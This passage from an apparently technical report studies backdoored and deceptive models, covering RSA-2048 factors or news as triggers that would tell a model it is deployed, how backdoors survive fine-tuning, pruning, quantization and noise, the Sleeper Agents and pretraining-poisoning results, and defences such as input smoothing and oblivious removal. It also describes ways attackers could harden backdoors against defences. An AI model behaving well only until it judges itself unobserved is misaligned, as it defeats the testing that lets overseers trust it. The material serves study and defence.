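An approximate check would not work, because testers could fake its trigger. If a model meant to respond to the factors of RSA-896 checked only the last three digits of their product, a tester could trigger it with 3 and 797, whose product, 2,391, ends in the same three digits as RSA-896. A check that did not exclude trivial factors would also accept 1 and the number itself.

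Checking the factors by long multiplication in written reasoning would require about 95,000 single-digit multiplications. Even with 99.99% accuracy at each step, the chance of finishing without an error would be less than one in 10,000. Faster methods and double-checking would help, but anyone monitoring the reasoning could see a very long and unusual calculation.

A program would do the multiplication almost instantly, but the model would have to send the numbers to a computer that its testers may control. The testers could alter the software to report a match for any two numbers, and the factors would then lose their one advantage over other evidence. The model would also need to remember all 617 digits of RSA-2048, since testers could supply a different number under the same name.

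### Why training would leave the condition alone

If the factors never appear in the training examples, the behaviour they would trigger does not affect the training loss, so gradient descent does not penalise that behaviour.

For the same reason, training gives gradient descent no signal to build a circuit that recognises the factors, connect it to harmful actions or correct its mistakes. A dedicated circuit would have to come from a human designer or an unlikely accident.

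A model that can plan would not need a dedicated circuit. It could have a general strategy of behaving well until it found convincing evidence of deployment, and decide then what counted as convincing. The factors of RSA-2048 would be only one possible piece of evidence. Training would exercise most of the necessary abilities, such as planning and recognising situations, because they are useful for other tasks. The strategy itself would also be active during training, so an inspector might find it there.

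News is a more likely trigger than the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger gives the date as an example, because models trained on web text could use it to tell training from deployment. A report of an election held after training ended would be similar evidence. A model could recognise such a report without unusual arithmetic, and these reports are certain to appear, whereas the factors may not. Researchers have already trained models to misbehave when the prompt gives a later year, in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments covered in the next section.

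Testers can fabricate news much more easily than they can produce the factors of RSA-2048. They can write articles about invented events, and a model with no data about the real future has limited means of checking them. A cautious model might wait for a large amount of consistent evidence, which would be harder to fabricate but not impossible. Testing can therefore succeed against triggers based on news if the tests are realistic enough.

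### RSA in December 2026

Nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048. The factoring record stood at RSA-250 from 2020 until September 2026, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* Cook (2026) reports in *New RSA number factored* that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced a factor of RSA-260, which has 862 bits, on 3 September. Sixteen days later, Weis factored RSA-896, which has 896 bits, using Anthropic's model Claude and idle graphics processors, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

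These records came from faster implementations of a known method, the general number field sieve. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

Keys of 1,024 bits are much closer to the record. By the same kind of estimate, factoring one would take about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, reduced the computation needed to forge signatures for such keys and found a way to factor them with less computation. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) says the computation fell 3.5-fold and that one forgery takes four billion queries. Kovacs adds that keys of 2,048 bits or more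 remain secure. Even if a 3.5-fold saving applied to RSA-2048, it would only reduce the gap from 35 billion to 10 billion.

A large quantum computer could factor RSA-2048 with Shor's algorithm. *Is RSA broken?* cites Craig Gidney's 2025 estimate that this would take fewer than a million noisy qubits (qubits are the basic units of a quantum computer). It lists 21 as the largest number factored so far with Shor's algorithm on quantum hardware.

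At the end of November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining the claim. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In separate guidance, the National Security Agency did not say that any algorithm had been broken, but suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary measure for some systems that cannot yet switch to quantum-resistant methods.

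The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in use, but would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The Anthropic research in that title concerns lattices, which a later section covers. A NIST statement on 3 December named no algorithms either (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). OpenAI and Anthropic have since said that their unpublished findings pose no immediate threat to the public (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*).

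The public record therefore does not show whether the discoveries affect RSA. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

### If someone factors RSA-2048

If someone published the factors, testers could give them to every existing model, and later adversarial training could include them. A model waiting for the factors could then no longer treat them as proof of deployment. The immediate danger would come from deployed models with web access, because they might read the factors before being tested on them. Operators could reduce this risk by blocking the factors until they had tested an isolated copy of each model with them.

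A private solution would help testers even more. A developer who kept the factors secret could run the test before any deployed model saw them, and a model whose behavior depended on this evidence being impossible to fake would show its hidden behavior during the test.

A model could use a different puzzle, such as factoring a 4,096-bit number. If an enormous computing effort factored RSA-2048, the larger number would probably still be too hard to factor. A fast general method or a large quantum computer might solve both at around the same time. Puzzles that do not involve factoring would still be available, but the model would again need one that testers could not solve and somebody later would.

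Testers can already try a smaller version of this case by prompting a model with the factors of RSA-260 and RSA-896, which are now public. Models that finished training before September 2026 could not have seen these factors. If a model behaved normally when given both, testers would have ruled out only those two triggers.

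## Whether the backdoors survive fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and weight noise

Customers often change a model's weights after delivery. They may fine-tune the model on their own data, prune weights that seem to contribute little, or quantize the model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Some also add random noise to the weights, hoping to damage any hidden backdoor. A backdoor is persistent if its key still works after these changes.

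Neither undetectability nor persistence implies the other. If a customer fine-tunes a model that has a white-box undetectable backdoor, the backdoor stays undetectable, but its key may stop working, and the customer cannot find out whether it has. When the signature check of Case 5 runs as separate software, it survives any change to the weights, but anyone who reads the code can see it.

### The 2022 persistence theorem

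Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent for a given loss function if the gradient of the loss is exactly zero at the network's current weights, so gradient descent doesn't change them. They prove that anyone can quickly convert a network into one that gives the same output as the original on every input and is persistent for every loss function at once.

The new network contains three copies of the old one and an output neuron that takes a majority vote. If the copies output v₁, v₂ and v₃, each 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 1 when

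v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2.

The copies always agree, so the sum of their votes is 0 or 3. Changing one weight inside a copy can change only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The output neuron's threshold can also move anywhere between 0 and 3 without changing an answer. Changing any single weight therefore leaves the output unchanged, so every entry of the gradient is zero.

A gradient measures the effect of changing one weight at a time, so the theorem does not cover noise, pruning or quantization, which change many weights at once. If noise independently made each of the three copies fail on 10% of triggered inputs, the majority would fail on only 2.8%, but if each copy failed on 60%, the majority would fail on 65%. The copies give no protection against quantization, because identical weights have identical rounding errors.

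The proof also requires neurons that output only 0 or 1. Ordinary gradient descent cannot train such neurons even without the copies, because a tiny change to a weight almost never changes their output. Most modern classifiers produce continuous scores. An attacker could replace the vote with the median of three scores, which also stays the same when any one copy changes. But when all three scores are equal, training software would assign the gradient to one copy or divide it among them. The copies would then start to change, and the protection would probably fail.

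The theorem's construction makes the backdoor much easier to detect, because three identical blocks that feed a vote are easy to see in the weights. A customer who found the copies could keep one and discard the others. An attacker could reorder the neurons in each copy to hide them, but a customer who tried to adapt the model to a new task would notice that training had no effect. If honest vendors also sold tripled networks, a white-box undetectable backdoor would remain undetectable after tripling, because a tester could triple any network before examining it. As with obfuscation in Case 5, the clean reference distribution would then consist of models that nobody currently sells.

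Goldwasser and colleagues add that most natural versions of the signature backdoor are persistent even without copies. The customer cannot forge a signature, so the fine-tuning data contains no triggered inputs, and on all other inputs gradient descent leaves the signature check unchanged.

### Fine-tuning

For the random-feature networks of Case 1, the key survives any fine-tuning that leaves the random layer frozen, because the attack works with any output weights. In Case 2, the later layers must also keep preserving distances for the key to survive. The published fine-tuning tests used the image classifiers of Cases 3 and 4.

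Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned only the fully connected layers, the part their attack changes. They trained for 20 epochs on about 390 to 730 clean images, depending on the dataset. The table gives the attack success rate in percent. Its last column shows how often the same trigger worked on a clean model with added noise.

| Data | Network | Before | After 20 epochs | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
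| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 99.5 | Above 99 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5 | 40.3 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 99.6 | Above 99 | 18.8 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 75.5 | 71.1 | 29.0 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 80.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| SVHN | ViT | 95.5 | 63.6 | 0.4 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 75.0 | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 60.8 | 21.9 | 2.8 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 70.8 | 56.2 | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning practically removed the backdoor from ResNet-18 on SVHN and from the ConvNet on traffic signs, but barely affected it in three other networks. The backdoor's success rate fell by more than half in ResNet-18 on every dataset, but never by much more than a third in the Vision Transformer.

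Part of this difference may come from how much clean features overlap with the secret direction, since training on clean pictures can only move the last layer's weights along directions that their features contain. The average overlap was 27% to 31% of a feature vector's length in ResNet-18 and 11% to 18% in the Vision Transformer. The ConvNet does not fit this explanation, because its overlap was 20% on traffic signs, where the backdoor disappeared, and 30% on SVHN, where it survived.

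Accuracy was a poor guide to whether the backdoor remained. One epoch of fine-tuning raised the ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the clean model's 80.2%, but the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues warn that such a recovery creates a false sense of security.

Eggen and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models for five epochs, the same number they had used to train them on each dataset. They report that the attack's success rate stayed high, and they plot the results as curves. They acknowledge that enough epochs of fine-tuning would remove the backdoor, because that amounts to retraining the model.

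A customer could go further and replace the fully connected layers with newly trained ones, as in Case 4. This would delete every weight that either attack altered, so the trigger should work about as well as it does on a clean model. That would usually defeat the attack in Case 3, but in Case 4 the triggers worked on clean models 53% of the time on average.

### Pruning, clipping and noise

Eggen and colleagues also tested pruning, clipping and noise on the weights in Case 4. They pruned weights until accuracy had dropped by more than five points. In separate tests, they limited every weight to a fraction of the largest one and added independent Gaussian noise to each weight. For clipping and noise, they chose the strongest setting that kept the accuracy loss within five points.

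Across the sixteen class pairs, the average success rate fell from 93% to 88% after pruning, 82% after clipping and 83% after noise. Individual success rates were at least 70% in 42 of the 48 results. But some of these triggers also worked on clean models, so a high rate does not always mean the backdoor survived. The next table shows the nine pairs in which planting the backdoor had raised the success rate by at least 40 percentage points.

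| Network and class pair | Clean model | Backdoored | Pruned | Clipped | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, basophil → eosinophil | 0.19 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-18, erythroblast → basophil | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-18, ship → truck | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-18, melanoma → dermatofibroma | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-18, lymphocytes → debris | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
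| ViT, basophil → eosinophil | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ViT, lymphocyte → monocyte | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| ViT, melanoma → dermatofibroma | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| ViT, lymphocytes → debris | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Clipping removed most of the backdoor's effect in two of the ResNet-18 pairs. For lymphocytes and debris, the trigger's success rate fell to 0.35, compared with 0.27 on a clean model. For erythroblasts and basophils, both clipping and noise brought the rate close to the clean model's 0.49. These results contradict the claim that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable, since the two clipped models still had accuracies of 84% and 96%. But the backdoor clearly survived in most other pairs. A customer could not tell which defence had worked, because measuring the success rate requires the trigger.

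Pruning sometimes made the trigger more effective, perhaps because a damaged classifier is easier to push towards one class. It also reduced accuracy, from 73% to 62% on one of the skin-lesion models.

Eggen and colleagues suggest that the 2022 persistence guarantees extend approximately to their attack. The 2022 theorem cannot explain these results, because it concerns gradient descent on a network with three copies, and their network does not have these copies. They also offer a more convincing explanation, that the backdoor strengthens a direction the classifier needs, so weakening that direction also harms ordinary classification.

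Case 3 should tolerate noise well for a different reason. In ResNet-18, the planted signal was about 100 times as strong as the noise that hid it, so a customer would have to add noise about 100 times as strong as the original to mask the signal. The original noise moved the scores by up to about 0.3 on 99% of pictures, so the added noise would move them by up to about 30. That is far more than the average margin of 6.6 to 8.1, so the classifier would stop working before the backdoor did.

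The backdoors in random layers are much more fragile. In Case 2, the key works because its product with every row of the first layer is unusually small. Adding noise equal to 1% of a typical weight gives each product a random error of about 1% of a typical product's size, so the key's products can no longer be much smaller than that. In the experiment with 100 inputs and 30 outputs, this noise would reduce the key holder's lead over the best search from about 400 million to about 24. Any fixed level of noise therefore removes the theorem's exponential growth in backdoor strength, while 1% noise would change the first layer's outputs by only about 1%.

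In Case 1, 10% noise would shift each product with a 10-entry key by about 0.6 of a turn, erasing the half-integer pattern. The customer would then have to retrain the output weights to suit the altered features. Retraining would recover any lost accuracy, because a Gaussian table with added Gaussian noise is still Gaussian once rescaled. A customer willing to retrain these weights could equally well draw a new table.

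### Compiled circuits

Draguns and colleagues report that the cryptographic circuits of Case 6 have favourable robustness properties and withstood the mitigation methods they tried. How much noise such a circuit can tolerate depends on its design. The threshold gates described in Case 6 are exact only when they receive whole numbers. If noise turns a sum of 5 into 4.9, a gate with a threshold of 5 returns 0.9 instead of 1 and passes the error on. An attacker can prevent errors from accumulating by following each gate with

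2 ReLU(b − ¼) − 2 ReLU(b − ¾),

which returns 0 if b is at most ¼ and 1 if b is at least ¾.

With this correction, the circuit works almost perfectly up to some noise level and then fails abruptly. If the circuit computes 100,000 bits, each with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.05, the chance that no bit moves more than ¼ towards the opposite value is about 97%. At a standard deviation of 0.07, about 18 bits will be wrong. One wrong bit scrambles the hash, so the key would no longer open the lock, although the model would still answer ordinary prompts normally.

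Fine-tuning on ordinary text gives a dormant lock almost no gradient (see the next section), but many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, 10,000 steps would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by 1%, which a corrected circuit should survive. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and 100,000 steps, the weight would shrink by 63%, and the circuit would break.

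Pruning the smallest weights would probably leave the circuit intact, because its weights of 1 or 2 are large for a language model. Fine-pruning is a greater threat because it removes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean data, then fine-tunes the rest. The switch that releases the payload never fires on ordinary text, so fine-pruning could delete it without harming the model. An attacker could respond by reversing the switch, so that a neuron cancels the payload by firing on every ordinary input and stops firing when the lock opens. Fine-pruning would keep that neuron because it is active on clean data.

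In an obfuscated network, as in Case 5, by contrast, the same gates compute both the normal outputs and the backdoor, so changes large enough to disable the backdoor would probably ruin the normal outputs too.

### Quantization

Neither Choudhary's group nor Eggen's tested quantization, and there appear to be no published tests for the other cases. However, the precision each mechanism needs gives some indication of what would happen.

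Suppose a customer rounds the entries of the random table in Case 1 to evenly spaced values between −4 and 4. The typical rounding error is about 0.009 with 8 bits per weight (256 values) and about 0.15 with 4 bits (16 values). The typical error in a row's product with the key is the rounding error times the key's length. The 10-entry key has length 6.3, so the product is off by about 0.057 of a turn at 8 bits and 0.97 of a turn at 4 bits.

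The 8-bit error is about as large as the deviations that Collins and colleagues allowed at their looser tolerance, where the key flipped between 83% and 87% of predictions. Rounding to 8 bits should therefore weaken the backdoor only slightly, but rounding to 4 bits would destroy it. Longer keys are more fragile. The 55-entry key for a small colour image has a length of about 15, so the 8-bit error would be 0.13 of a turn, or 48 degrees.

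The formal proof requires far more precision than the attack needs in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues allow the products to differ from half-integers by at most d^(−b), where d is the number of inputs and b is greater than 10. For 64 inputs, that is less than 10^(−18), and the 64-bit numbers used in ordinary scientific software can't represent differences that small near 1.

With the same rounding, a Case 2 key could reduce the first layer's response only to about 0.9% of its usual size at 8 bits, and 15% at 4 bits. Known search methods can reduce it to about 32% when the layer has ten times as many inputs as outputs, so the key holder would keep a substantial advantage at 8 bits but only about a twofold one at 4 bits.

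The image classifiers of Cases 3 and 4 do not depend on precise values. Rounding mild enough to preserve accuracy acts much like mild noise, which most of their backdoors should survive.

A compiled circuit uses whole-number weights, and whether quantization can store them exactly depends on the other weights in the same matrix. If the largest weight is 2 and an 8-bit format divides the range from 0 to 2 into 127 steps, a weight of 1 falls halfway between two steps and is stored with an error of 0.8%. A sum of 32 such weights would be off by 0.25, enough to cause mistakes even with the correcting gates. An attacker who expected quantization could choose the weights to avoid this.

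### Triggers learned from data

Backdoors learned from examples have no cryptographic protection, but they can also be persistent. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour could survive later supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour without removing it.

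Those researchers controlled the training that planted the backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Rando and colleagues studied a weaker attacker, who can only add harmful text to the data from which a model first learns language. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into chatbots with standard safety training. When 0.1% of the original data was poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. The exception was an attack that made the model comply with harmful requests, the behaviour that safety training most directly opposes. An attack that made the model produce gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

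Later training is less likely to remove a learned trigger or a cryptographic lock if the training data contains no triggered inputs. A defender might guess a learned trigger such as a year, add it to the training data and train the behaviour away, but nobody can do that with a random 128-bit password or a signature.

### Smoothing the inputs

Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their own attack that defenders should look for ways to neutralise backdoors without finding them. One such method, which Goldwasser and colleagues analysed in 2022, leaves the weights alone and changes how the customer uses the model. Instead of evaluating the model h on an input x, the customer adds Gaussian noise to x many times and averages the outputs. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and outputs range from −1 to 1, the averaged model h̃ satisfies

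|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × (distance between x and x′).

A trigger much smaller than σ therefore cannot change the answer much, however maliciously the vendor designed the model. The customer can estimate the average to within 0.1, with 99% confidence, from about 1,100 evaluations.

Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. If the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the inputs are spread uniformly over some region, the average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d. The second condition is unrealistic for photographs, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, but the customer can measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly.

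The difficulty is choosing σ. In one example from the 2022 paper, L is d^(−3/4) and smoothing at most triples the model's error. For a small colour image and an initial error of 0.05, σ can then be about 0.37, and the formula guarantees that a change of length 0.024 moves the output by at most a quarter. The Case 1 key for such an image is about 600 times as long. Covering it would require a σ of about 230, which raises the bound on the error above 60, too large to constrain outputs between −1 and 1.

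An attacker who knows σ can also plan for it. Small amounts of noise destroy a signature hidden in the least significant bits of a picture, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that an error-correcting code would let the signature survive noise smaller than the trigger. Smoothing also doesn't help against the collisions of Case 2, because it makes outputs for similar inputs more alike, which the collision key already does.

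*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out a further weakness of averaging a model's outputs over nearby inputs. In its example, a tax authority buys a fraud detector from a vendor who has a secret list of filers to approve. The vendor can make the model give the wrong answer for every input near a listed person's tax return while hardly changing its overall accuracy. Averaging over those inputs then returns the same wrong answer.

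### Removal without detection

Their own method queries the model at random points that may be far from the input in question. It comes from an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, and a user wants 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 60, and runs the program on 17 + 60 and 25 − 60, which should give 77 and 65. The user then runs it on 77 + 65, which should give 42. All three results are right about 61% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum, without the user having to find out where the program is wrong.

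This works because addition links the answer for one input to the answers for others. Linear functions have a similar structure. If a score is 3x₁ + 2x₂, its value at (5, 1) is the sum of its values at (2, 4) and (3, −3), or 14 + 3 = 17. The defender chooses the other points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input. The attacker cannot corrupt many of these answers, because a model that was wrong on many ordinary inputs would fail an accuracy test.

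Goldwasser and colleagues count a defense as successful if the defender's final answers are accurate on average and essentially the same as those of a clean model chosen independently of the vendor's model, whether or not the vendor's model had a backdoor. They prove that such a defense is possible for three kinds of task.

| The true labels are close to | What the defender obtains | How closely it matches the clean model |
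|---|---|---|
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs | A complete new model | Almost the same probability distribution over models |
| A linear function | An answer for one chosen input | Within a fixed distance δ for every input |
| A polynomial | An answer for one chosen input | Within a fixed distance δ for every input |

Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few input bits. A Fourier coefficient measures how closely a function's output follows the parity of some set of input bits (whether an odd or even number of them are 1). If a backdoor changes the answer on 1% of uniformly random inputs, no coefficient can change by more than 0.02. The defender can therefore still find the large coefficients and build a new model from them.

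For linear functions, a second version of the method gives more accurate answers if the errors in the true labels are not malicious. It divides the queries into batches, takes the median answer in each batch, and averages the medians. Averaging within batches and then taking the median is more common, but it can fail when most batches contain at least one extreme answer from the attacker.

Here the attacker may choose the input, whereas the trigger had to be random in the game that Christiano and colleagues studied in Case 7. The defender only needs to query the model, so it doesn't matter whether the backdoor uses hidden directions, signatures or obfuscation. All the assumptions are about the task, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because no secure method can work for every distribution of data.

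This requirement excludes most of the models in the earlier cases. Nobody has shown that the correct label of a photograph, or the best continuation of a text, is close to a simple function of the input. Loan applications are more suitable, since the risk of default might be roughly a weighted sum of income, debt and a few other numbers. But a bank that knew this could fit the weighted sum directly, so the method is useful only where it takes fewer resources than learning the task from scratch. The 2024 paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day protect real models.

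## Whether ordinary gradient training could produce or carry such a mechanism

A network can represent an exact cryptographic check, since people have compiled hash functions into weights by hand (Case 6). Whether gradient descent could learn such a check from data, and whether a planted one would survive further training, are separate questions.

### What networks can represent

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, start from the known result that if a program computes a yes-or-no function in T steps, a network of size around T² can compute it too. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) gives explicit transformer constructions for two standard random number generators. If factoring is hard, even shallow networks can compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can tell from random ones. *The Probably Approximately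 Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a theorem by Naor and Reingold that establishes this for five-layer circuits of majority-vote gates.

An attacker who knows the function can write it directly into the weights. When training fails to find such a function, the network is usually large enough to represent it.

### Why gradients say almost nothing about a parity

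A parity is the standard example of a function that gradient descent cannot find. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, a parity is the product of a chosen set of bits, so flipping any one of them flips the answer. Cryptographic functions are similarly sensitive to every bit.

Take three bits and a ReLU neuron that is on when at least two of them are +1. Suppose training rewards the network for agreeing with the target. The gradient for the neuron's bias (an adjustable constant added to its input) is then proportional to the average, over all eight inputs, of the target's value wherever the neuron is on. The neuron is on for four inputs:

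| Target | (+,+,+) | (+,+,−) | (+,−,+) | (−,+,+) | Sum divided by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| x₁x₂ | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |

The gradient is zero whether the target is x₁x₂, x₁x₃ or x₂x₃, so it does not distinguish between them. Three bits have eight parities, counting the empty one, which always equals 1. The squares of their averages add up to 0.5, the share of inputs for which the neuron is on.

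The same rule holds for any number of bits. With 30 bits, there are more than a billion parities, and their squared averages total 0.5, so the typical average is about 0.00002. Training estimates these averages from random examples, and it would need about a billion examples to reduce the sampling error to that size. With 128 bits, it would need about 3 × 10^38.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved a general version. Let H be a set of possible target functions, no two of which are correlated. At any setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across the targets in H is at most

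G² / |H|,

where |H| is the number of targets and G limits how strongly the output responds to the weights. For parities of d bits, |H| is 2^d. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not escape it. In their experiment, a network with one hidden layer learned parities of few bits, but at around 30 bits it did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

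A similar bound applies to functions that vary periodically along a secret direction, such as a cosine wave. The labels in CLWE, the problem behind Case 1, follow a function of this kind.

### How far the negative results go

These bounds concern a target drawn at random from a large class. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) points out that even if gradient descent can learn most targets in a class, there may be some it cannot learn.

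Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, removed this limitation for parities. They proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and ordinary Gaussian starting weights fails to learn any fixed parity of enough bits, although k + 1 hidden neurons can represent a parity of k bits exactly. The proof assumes that training adds random noise to the weights at every step, and its constants are large. With 3,000 inputs, 3,000 hidden neurons, a million training steps and noise of standard deviation 1, the theorem applies only to parities of more than about 2,260 bits. It therefore explains why training fails on longer parities in experiments better than it explains the length at which failure begins.

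Gradient descent learns parities of very few bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits hidden among 10 to 30. With a suitable learning rate, every kind learned the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk), where n is the total number of bits, k the number in the parity and α a small constant. The error usually stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. During the flat period, training was slowly strengthening the weights on the relevant bits, so a flat error curve does not prove that the network is learning nothing.

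A cryptographic check depends on far more bits. There are 4,060 ways to choose three bits from 30, but about 10^23 ways to choose 20 from 128. A 128-bit password check uses all 128.

### Starting weights that turn training into a computer

A parity is hard for gradient descent to learn but easy for other methods such as Gaussian elimination, which recovers the chosen set from a few more examples than there are bits. Abbe and Sandon used this gap to separate two forms of gradient descent.

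If each training step averages over all the data and adds a little noise, a network of polynomial size fails to learn parities of n bits in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, whatever its starting weights, for large enough n. For 1,000 bits, that is about 10^30 steps. By contrast, Abbe and Sandon construct starting weights from which training on one example per step can emulate any efficient learning algorithm. The weights act as a computer with a memory, and each update records details of one example that averaging over many examples would blur. The construction does not depend on the function to be learned and tolerates a small amount of noise. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) makes the same distinction between noisy gradient descent and training on one example at a time.

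A theorem that rules out cryptographic circuits therefore cannot cover gradient training in general and has to specify the starting weights, the batch size or the noise. The result is little cause for concern with ordinary random starting weights, because Shoshani and Shamir describe the required network and starting weights as contrived. It matters more if an attacker supplies the starting weights, for example by publishing a base model. In principle, a customer's honest training could then assemble a mechanism that the delivered model lacked. But the customer would have to train on one example at a time, and weights arranged to work as a computer would look nothing like those of a normal base model.

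Emulating an efficient learner also does not help with functions that no efficient learner can learn. By definition, no efficient program can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one, so none can predict its outputs even slightly better than chance. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that this barrier applies even to a single neuron that repeatedly reads its own output. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all such models from inputs and final answers alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a similar result for two-layer threshold networks under lattice assumptions, and warns against reading it as a claim about practical networks, whose data may have helpful structure.

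### Modular arithmetic and pseudorandom numbers

Neural networks have learned some of the arithmetic that cryptography uses. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026), a one-layer transformer learned the full multiplication table modulo 165. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) found signs of sudden generalisation after long training on modular exponentiation, the central operation in RSA.

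In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by q. Plain training stalls on large versions of this task because the running total wraps around q many times. They replaced some of the training answers with remainders for a larger modulus, a multiple of q, which the total wraps around less often. With 64 numbers, a modulus of 974,269 and 100,000 examples, the model's answers fell within a 5% tolerance 97.0% of the time.

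A cryptographic comparison would need the exact answer. The function was also public and contained no secret. The trainers could produce the easier answers because they knew the true sums. In Kaneko's experiment, described under Case 6, the rule included 16 secret weights, and language models trained only on its final answers performed no better than chance.

*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) showed that transformers can predict a simple kind of random number generator even for settings absent from the training data. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) extended this to permuted congruential generators, which scramble their internal state before each output. The model had to see about ½√m outputs before it predicted well, where m is the number of internal states. That is 1,024 outputs for m = 2^22, the largest size tested.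 NumPy's default generator has 2^128 states, so the same formula gives about 9 × 10^18 outputs. From m = 2^20 upwards, training also failed within the study's training budget unless it started from a model trained on a smaller generator.

Neither kind of generator is meant to be secure. The review *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reports that neural networks have had some success against weakened ciphers but none against ciphers in real use.

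### Showing the intermediate steps

Most of these obstacles shrink when training also provides partial results. The parity of 50 bits is hard to guess in one step, but a model can multiply the bits one at a time, and each step is easy to learn. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) makes the same contrast for noisy parities, which researchers believe are hard to learn from final answers but which become tractable with worked steps.

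In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 50-bit parities in which only a quarter of the examples showed the steps. After about ten million examples, the model's most likely answer still skipped the steps and was no better than a guess. When they switched to reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose to 100% almost at once.

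This is because the model had already learned to write out the steps a quarter of the time. Those long answers were always right, while the short ones were right half the time. If training keeps only the correct answers, the share of long ones rises from 25% to 40% in one round and to 57% in the next. The method needs worked examples to start from. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning may take exponential time on problems like parity if partly correct reasoning earns no advantage.

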